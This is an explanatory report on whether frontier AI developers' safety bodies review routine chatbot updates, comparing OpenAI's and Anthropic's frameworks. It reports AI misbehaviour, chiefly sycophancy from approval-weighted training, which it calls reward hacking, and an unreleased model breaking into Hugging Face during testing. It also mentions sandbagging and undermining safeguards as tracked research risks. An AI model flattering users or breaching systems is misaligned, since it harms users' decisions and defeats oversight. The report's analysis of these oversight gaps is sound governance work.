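# Do frontier AI developers' safety governance bodies review routine chatbot updates?

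## What is a routine chatbot update, and who might review it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, whose models run Google's Gemini chatbot. Each has published a safety framework, which is a policy for managing the most severe risks its models might pose, and each has people whose job is to judge those risks. They are the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, and a set of internal councils at Google DeepMind. This report calls all of them severe-risk bodies.

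OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves "severe" for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks, such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

Most changes to a chatbot, such as adjusting its tone or releasing a slightly better version, have no visible connection to severe risks. A routine update is a change to the training, tone or instructions of a chatbot already in use that the developer does not present as a major new model. The bodies that oversee severe risks might review such updates, or they might deal only with large gains in capability. To find out, we need to know how developers make these changes and who can stop one.

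### How a chatbot gets its manner

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code, adjusting it each time towards the right answer. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no consistent way of responding to people. If someone asks it a question, it may well respond with three more questions, because text often continues that way.

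Post-training turns the base model into one that people can talk to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training process rates them. The model is then adjusted to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely.

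The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities the developer wants. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. These signals can conflict, so their relative weights matter as much as which ones are included. Giving more weight to whether users like an answer tends to produce a more pleasing model, even if the model learns no new facts.

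A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions, which users usually don't see, together with whatever the user types. Rewriting them doesn't change the model itself, but even a one-sentence instruction to be warm or blunt can change its answers a good deal.

Post-training can change a model's capabilities as well as its manner. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, one of its reasons was that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, gives further post-training as an example of something that could materially change a model's capabilities. An update that involves only post-training therefore has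 to be tested to determine whether it affects capabilities or only personality.

### From a prompt edit to a new model

The quickest change is a prompt edit, which can reach users within minutes. Retraining a model takes longer, and so does reversing it. In April 2025, OpenAI decided that an update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too flattering. Staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

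Retraining a model's personality is a larger job. OpenAI calls its regular improvements to the models in ChatGPT "mainline updates". It counted five major ones in GPT-4o's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training. Staff often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate model, so even a modest update may contain changes that behave differently together than they did apart. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in June 2024 and again in April 2025 could have talked to two different models.

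Developers also change the product around the model, such as by letting a chatbot draw on earlier conversations with the same user. This memory feature can also affect the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI found that it sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

A point release carries a new version number (4.1 after 4, say) and often some gain in ability. Companies also release smaller, cheaper models distilled from larger ones, meaning that the small model is trained to imitate the large one. The least routine release is a new flagship model, such as OpenAI's Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding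 each step. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The severe-risk bodies exist to judge models that may have crossed one.

The label on a change does not reliably indicate its effects. The developer chooses the version number and decides whether to announce anything, and it can misjudge what a change will do. For example, OpenAI had expected the update that made GPT-4o flattering to be fairly subtle.

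### A warmer chatbot

A developer might retrain a chatbot with slightly more weight on user approval. The new version is warmer and more agreeable, but it scores the same on capability tests and is no better than last week's at mathematics, programming, biology or breaking into computers. The developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people prefer it. But when a man writes that he is about to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant, the new version tells him he is brave to back his family, instead of asking about the restaurant's accounts as the old version would have. One of the company's testers is uneasy about the new model but has no measurement to support the concern.

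The tester has a qualitative concern, a judgement that something is wrong which no existing measurement shows. Nobody in the example gains any ability to make a weapon. Any harm is probably slight in most conversations and serious in a few, spread over a very large number of people. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a similar real case. A developer could also get part of the effect without retraining, by adding a line about warmth to the system prompt, and then different people might review the change, or nobody might.

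### Three layers of review

The warmer chatbot would first go through launch review, the ordinary internal process for deciding whether to release a model or product change. OpenAI described its process in May 2025. The company ran a candidate model through offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on topics such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model in sessions informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, and then a small A/B test.

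Some of these checks carried more weight than others. The safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result could by itself stop a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Checks for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, applied to potentially frontier models. Red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, applied to frontier models and risky new products. A GPT-4o update that made the model warmer but left its scores unchanged would not obviously qualify for either severe-risk checks or red teaming.

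According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while separate expert reviews and forums handle the many applications built on those models. The warmer chatbot might therefore go to different reviewers depending on whether the change came from retraining the model or rewording an instruction inside an app.

The severe-risk body sits above the launch review, and its powers differ considerably between companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results for deployments that the Preparedness Framework covers, may ask for further testing, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's term, and can delay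 a release only for as long as leadership is willing to wait.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer and the chief executive also jointly give final approval to the company's Risk Reports, which periodically assess the dangers its models pose. The officer can presumably withhold approval where the policy requires it.

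Google DeepMind's arrangement is less clear-cut. Google DeepMind (2025) described a Responsibility and Safety Council as its internal review group. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works closely with that group. It analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and recommends safety measures.

The highest level of review is a board or a trust. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases", which does not suggest that it would review a change in a chatbot's tone.

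Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The policy requires the board and the trust to give their approval only when marginal risk plays a major part in the argument for going ahead, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on long-term questions, but Google does not describe it as approving launches.

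Worries about severe risk have delayed work, though such risks are very different from a chatbot being too positive about a restaurant. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of such training remained on hold. It wanted the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

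### What outsiders can know

What a policy requires is easily confused with what a company does. Written scope is what a document requires, stated practice is what a company says it does, and documented practice is what is known to have happened in a particular case. The Preparedness Framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group to review covered deployments, which is written scope. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, which is stated practice. Documented practice would be a named launch that such a concern blocked, with a date and preferably a second source.

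Safety frameworks are the main evidence of governance bodies' written scope, and they change often. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the fourth revision since version 3.0 in February. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, partly because an unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026). In September OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra.

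A system card is a developer's public report on the testing of a model, issued at or near release. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a routine update may well have none. Companies can reveal much more in accounts of their own failures. The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service outage, except that the fault was a personality bug (Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account). OpenAI still chose which facts to include, and companies have little reason to publish such an account of a failure that nobody noticed.

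Court records can reveal internal messages and sworn testimony that no company would volunteer, though a complaint alone gives only one side's allegations. Journalists also obtain inside information, with mixed results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, then updated the article with OpenAI's response that the team remains. An outsider cannot tell from this exchange who now does the team's work.

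The main documents missing from the public record are the agendas and minutes of the severe-risk bodies. OpenAI commits to documenting internally the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, and the public gets results for major deployments. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a version, with any redactions marked, every three to six months rather than with each new model. Neither company promises to publish a list of the updates its severe-risk body considered, or of those that never reached it. The warmer chatbot might have no system card or announcement, and the public documents would not show whether the Safety Advisory Group had considered it.

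## Does OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group review routine updates?

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group usually does not review routine updates. A model goes to the group when it might have reached a dangerous level of ability that OpenAI has not already planned for, and a change of tone gives little reason to suspect that. However, the framework does not exempt updates as a class, and whether it requires review is less clear for an update to one of OpenAI's most powerful models than for an update to a weaker one. OpenAI is rewriting the framework but does not appear to have published a replacement.

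### How a model reaches the group

In the framework, OpenAI tracks model capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. Models at either threshold need strong safeguards before release, and those at the Critical threshold also need them during development.

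Before releasing a model that the framework covers, staff run a set of automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the framework's actual threshold. To find the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside organisation.

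Interpreting the test scores takes considerable judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a biological weapon. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology questions, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which approximates a strong human expert's score. It scored 41% on a test of repairing published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. It scored 63% on a third test, of practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. But Astra had refused to answer many of that test's questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra also passed the threshold on the fourth test. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but warned that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative.

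If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the framework does not require approval from the board's Safety and Security Committee before a launch.

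Astra went through this process quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in the model. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI, the internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision to launch. OpenAI's account documents the process in practice, but only for a flagship model that plainly qualified for review.

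### Which updates qualify

Section 3.2 contains the framework's most important rule for routine updates. It covers the release of a new model or an update if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks at that threshold. The table lists OpenAI's four examples of qualifying deployments alongside a change of tone, which OpenAI does not mention.

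| Change | Position under section 3.2 |
|---|---|
| A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | Qualifies |
| An AI agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially extends the frontier of ability | Qualifies |
| A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it | Qualifies if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| An incremental update or a distilled model | Qualifies if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
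| Retraining for a warmer tone | Probably doesn't qualify, unless someone has reason to think that abilities rose or safeguards weakened |

Because of the word "unexpectedly", the fourth example, read literally, leaves out an incremental update that OpenAI expected to be much more capable. The general rule would presumably still cover that update, since it would have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

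A more serious problem is that the rule is circular. OpenAI can only find out that an update's gain was unexpectedly large by testing it, but the framework requires the tests only for models it already covers. Staff therefore need some other reason to test an update. Suppose the warmer chatbot's training also included a large batch of chemistry tutoring, and its score on ordinary science questions rose by two points. Someone would have to decide whether that is enough to justify running the biology tests, because the framework sets no threshold.

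Running the automated tests on every update would mostly solve this, but the framework doesn't require it. OpenAI designed the tests with frequent releases in mind, and one of its stated reasons for version 2 was that faster deployment needs evaluations that scale. Testing every update would also produce some false alarms. Astra's scores on several of the biology tests jumped, and OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training, because Astra refused more often and the tests count refusals as successes. An update that only made a chatbot more cautious could therefore look like a gain in dangerous knowledge.

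When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. It could rule that the framework covers an update that product staff regarded as minor. But someone has to notice the ambiguity and bring it to the group, and the framework does not give anyone that job. Nor does it require staff to send the group a list of the updates they judged to be out of scope. Staff can therefore exclude an update without the group's knowledge. The ambiguity also has to concern dangerous capabilities, so the provision would be little help to a tester who thinks the new tone is bad for people.

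### Why tone is not a tracked risk

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition does not by itself exclude harm from a chatbot's personality, because it does not specify a single event and a popular chatbot talks to a huge number of people. If 20 million of them each lost $10,000 on plans that the chatbot should have questioned, the total would be $200 billion. Nobody has shown that flattery does damage on this scale.

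The five criteria for a Tracked Category do more to exclude it. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is all of the following:

- **Plausible.** There must be an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm. For flattery, each step is easy to imagine, though the total is speculative.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. A qualitative concern fails here by definition, until someone turns it into a test.
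- **Severe.** There must be a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the scale above.
- **Net new.** The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, taking scale and cost into account. Flatterers are an old problem. A tireless one for every user, at almost no cost, arguably isn't.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm must be felt at once, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Harm from a bad tone builds up slowly, and OpenAI can restore the previous model in about a day.

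The second and fifth criteria are the hardest for concerns about a chatbot's personality to meet. The fifth makes sense for a body that guards against sudden catastrophes, although rolling back an update does not undo harm it has already caused, such as someone losing their savings. The second has the awkward effect that the less OpenAI knows about how to measure a risk, the less likely the group is to give it regular attention.

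The framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews of these abilities. The list covers acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It does not include a model's influence on the people who talk to it.

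The first version of the framework tracked persuasion alongside the other risks. Its Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2, which dropped persuasion, as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. It would instead rely on its ban on political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations and its support for labelling AI-made content. It also mentioned continuing research, outside the framework, on its models' "relational capabilities" and their effect on emotional well-being. Nothing else in the framework document comes as close to describing a chatbot that is too warm.

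The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the company's reasoning. Its response was that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be restored at least as a Research Category. A language model's opinion is weak evidence about policy, but the recommendation is reasonable. The old Critical threshold was so extreme that a mildly flattering chatbot would never have come near it. Even so, a persuasion category would have given staff a standing reason to measure how well each new model could persuade people and to show the Safety Advisory Group the results.

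### The warmer chatbot on a weaker model

Suppose first that OpenAI makes the warmer chatbot from a model that it has judged to be below the High threshold in all three areas. A footnote to section 3.2 deals with this case. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from such a parent will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (To quantize a model is to store its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run.)

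The warmer version scores the same as the old one on every capability test, so staff do not have to write a Capabilities Report or inform the Safety Advisory Group of the update. The tester's unease does not change this, because it concerns what the chatbot will say about the restaurant rather than its capabilities. Under OpenAI's rules, only someone in the ordinary launch review could stop this release.

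This was the normal case when OpenAI published version 2. The company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That has changed. In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and the footnote does not exempt the descendants of such a model.

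### The same change made to Astra

Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. If OpenAI gave Astra the warmer tone, the updated model would clearly have a plausible chance of reaching the Critical threshold, since Astra has already reached it. Whether the framework covers the update would therefore depend on the second condition in section 3.2. If the existing Safeguards Report still addresses the risks, the update falls outside the framework, even though Astra is one of the most dangerous models OpenAI has built. OpenAI expects this to be common, writing that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those already in place.

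The old report might no longer hold, partly because some of Astra's protections are in its trained behaviour. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Training that rewards agreeableness could plausibly make a model refuse less. OpenAI also uses classifiers that monitor patterns of activity inside the model and pause an answer that may be about to turn harmful. These patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes the classifiers for each model separately. Retraining Astra's personality might shift the patterns enough to require checking the classifiers again.

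The tester might also have an argument based on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes alignment as the company's primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework lists "lying to the user to appease them" as an example of evidence against a claim that a model reliably follows instructions. A chatbot that calls a bad investment brave is at least close to doing that. The tester could therefore argue that flattery weakens part of the case for Astra's safety and that the Safety Advisory Group ought to look at it, but could not make the same argument about the weaker model.

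It is unclear how far this argument would get, since the appendix is explicitly illustrative and encouragement is not always a lie. The framework also lacks a standard for deciding when a Safeguards Report is out of date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, praised the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". So if the warmer Astra refused 89% of forbidden requests instead of 91.5%, nothing in the framework would settle whether the old report still applied. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but finding that evidence again depends on someone having looked.

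An update could also qualify because of another change that came with the new tone. Self-improvement is the one area where Astra is still below the High threshold. It fixed 78% of the bugs in a set of 41 taken from OpenAI's own research experiments, below the company's indicative threshold for High. An update that combined a warmer tone with much better debugging might cross that threshold and go to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the group judges each deployment's abilities in the tracked areas and the risks that remain after safeguards, so it would assess the debugging and might never discuss the tone.

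### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's second framework, from May 2026, is broader. It exists to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm: a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Its four risk categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which brings back something similar to persuasion.

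OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. A chatbot that is too kind about a restaurant may not count, because there is no obvious strategy behind it. OpenAI treats even clear cases of manipulation more lightly than the other three risks. It has defined three tiers of danger for each of those risks, describing what a model at each tier can do, but has defined none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

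This is a fair point for influence operations, because a propaganda campaign involves many accounts and messages, and any one message may look harmless. The reasoning is weaker for flattery, which shows up in individual answers. Staff can put the restaurant question to the old and new versions before release and compare the answers. Waiting for evidence from users makes the least sense for flattery because it is the easiest kind of influence to see beforehand.

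The Frontier Governance Framework does more to address untested updates. OpenAI writes a Model Report for each model the framework covers. Where EU law applies, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Further training that materially changes capabilities is one example, and new ways of connecting the model to OpenAI's other systems or a serious incident could also qualify. For its most capable models, OpenAI considers every six months whether the report needs updating. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

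Separately, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. The release of an updated model is one possible trigger, so staff could test a routine update without first having evidence that it was more capable. But the tests are optional, and because they cover the same severe risks, the warmer chatbot would probably pass them.

The provision also does not specify who sees the results. The section on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment. OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks includes the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but only "as available and appropriate". The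 lighter tests therefore give OpenAI a second chance to examine an updated model, but it is unclear whether the results would reach the group.

### What OpenAI has done with smaller releases

Disputes over whether smaller releases need high-level review predate the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and Microsoft previously had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Books, press reports and testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, describe a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 from November 2023, needed that board's approval. Section 3.2 now gives the Safety Advisory Group the authority to settle such questions if someone brings them to the group.

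OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025, a day before the date on version 2 of the framework, and published no system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The first of the framework's four examples also uses the term "frontier model", which the framework does not define. The Safety Advisory Group could still have considered GPT-4.1 without leaving any public trace, because OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments".

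The board's Safety and Security Committee has gained power over the same period. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board on crucial safety decisions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, the committee's leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would examine. When Altman left the committee that September, OpenAI announced that management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a launch.

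The committee's powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The agreements let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. That formally puts the committee in a better position than the Safety Advisory Group to stop a worrying chatbot that is below every threshold. But the committee would have to know about the chatbot, and the briefings that OpenAI described were about major releases.

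Astra's system card partly shows what happens after a large launch. Its change log lists an appendix that OpenAI added in September 2026 for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another added a week later for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. So OpenAI does publish something about at least some releases that build on a flagship model. The card also provides limited evidence about less publicized changes. Its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. OpenAI evidently keeps changing its models after release and runs safety tests on some of the changed versions, if only to have a baseline for the next model.

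The card also includes a measurement close to the tester's worry. OpenAI tests how Astra responds to users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. These results appear among the general safety tests, separate from the Preparedness section that covers the Safety Advisory Group's tracked risks. OpenAI divided the work similarly in its 2025 account of its voluntary commitments. Platform safety teams watch how models behave in use and pass on what they learn, while the Safety Advisory Group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards.

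The coming rewrite of the framework could move these boundaries. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates to 2023 and that models are now reaching Critical thresholds that were only hypothetical then. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached those thresholds, but Astra arrived before the update. The new safeguards OpenAI has described so far mainly address models that act without authorization. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges them by stage, from sealed research environments to alignment tests before internal use and monitoring after release.

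These changes might come to cover a chatbot's personality, although that is not their purpose. In August, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. One behaviour it said it was worried about was reward hacking, which it defined as finding ways to earn high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. A chatbot that has learned to win approval by praising bad investments fits that definition rather well. If the next framework makes evidence about reward hacking a condition of release for updates as well as new models, the tester would have a much stronger case for a review by the Safety Advisory Group.

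## Does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer review routine updates?

Anthropic's policy requires the officer to review routine updates only as part of a periodic report, not one at a time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest version, the officer and the chief executive approve a Risk Report on all the company's public models every three to six months. The report considers only catastrophic risks, and the officer often receives it well after a small update has been released. Until February 2026, the requirement depended on how much a model had advanced since the last full assessment.

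### One officer and the word "relevant"

The Responsible Scaling Officer is one staff member, whereas OpenAI has a group. The officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, decides how to interpret unclear passages, reviews major contracts and handles reports of noncompliance. Most importantly for this question, the officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, so at least at that point, the person who could refuse to approve a model was also a leader of the company's research.

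Anthropic does not define "relevant". On a narrow reading, a deployment is relevant only if someone has written a risk assessment for it, and nobody is likely to write one for a change of tone. On a broad reading, the word could cover any change to a model that might pose catastrophic risks. The officer also interprets the policy, so could adopt the broad reading at any time. But, as at OpenAI, staff don't have to report every update, so the officer might not hear about some of the updates that the broad reading would cover.

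### The old test: "notably more capable"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had a much more exact trigger. Staff began with a preliminary assessment, which compared a model with the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. If the model was "notably more capable", it needed a comprehensive assessment of its own. Either of two conditions was enough:

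- The model showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of the model had accumulated.

Effective compute measures a model's improvement by the extra computing power that would have been needed to produce it. If a new model does as well on biology and programming tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if Anthropic achieved the gain with better algorithms rather than more chips. Anthropic acknowledged that the concept was fairly new and that how to measure it was an open research question.

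Anthropic measured the six-month condition in calendar time because it had no way to estimate how much fine-tuning added. This made it the more important condition for routine updates. Small changes to a chatbot might each leave its effective compute unchanged, but the model would still be due for a comprehensive assessment after six months. The original 2023 policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic doubled it in October 2024, arguing that the shorter interval forced staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy updates page that it finished one round of testing three days late before that change.

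Version 2.2 also let the officer order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither condition. Otherwise, for a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary".

In a comprehensive assessment, staff worked out the most likely routes to catastrophe and tested a version of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. They sent their Capability Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the model was safely below the capability thresholds and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

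### Two point releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, eleven weeks after Opus 4. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, the company described it as an incremental improvement that met neither of the Responsible Scaling Policy's conditions for being notably more capable, so the policy required no new evaluations. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's abilities and check its own assumptions. It kept Opus 4.1 under the same AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as Opus 4, which include stronger security against model theft and classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons.

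Anthropic voluntarily did more than its policy required. Version 2.2 of the policy did not require a Capability Report for Opus 4.1, and a release would ordinarily have reached the Responsible Scaling Officer through that report. If a new version of Anthropic's flagship model did not need a report, an update that only changed a model's tone would not need one either.

Claude Opus 4.6, a point release from early 2026, went through much more review. Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force, and one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling the threshold out had become harder and now took more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason, when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a separate report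 on sabotage risk for any future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published that report for Opus 4.6, also on February 10.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, concentrated on Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

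The release numbered .1 led to voluntary tests, while the one numbered .6 led to a formal determination and two long reports, because the models differed in what they could do. Both cases show Anthropic examining a point release, but neither is evidence about smaller changes made without a new version number.

### From a trigger to a calendar

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The company had practised the format in late October with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer.

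According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its August report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. An update released on July 16 would have missed that report. Because the next one can come up to six months later, the update might wait until mid-February 2027, seven months after its release. The old rule allowed about the same delay, because staff had roughly a month to finish the assessment once six months of fine-tuning had accumulated.

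Under Anthropic's current rules, a short-lived update could go unreported unless it involved a noteworthy change to the company's protections against catastrophic risk. If Anthropic released a new version on July 16 and replaced it in November, that version would not be publicly deployed on the next coverage date, and the policy does not require the next report to cover it. An update as short-lived as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o could also be released and withdrawn between two reports without appearing in either.

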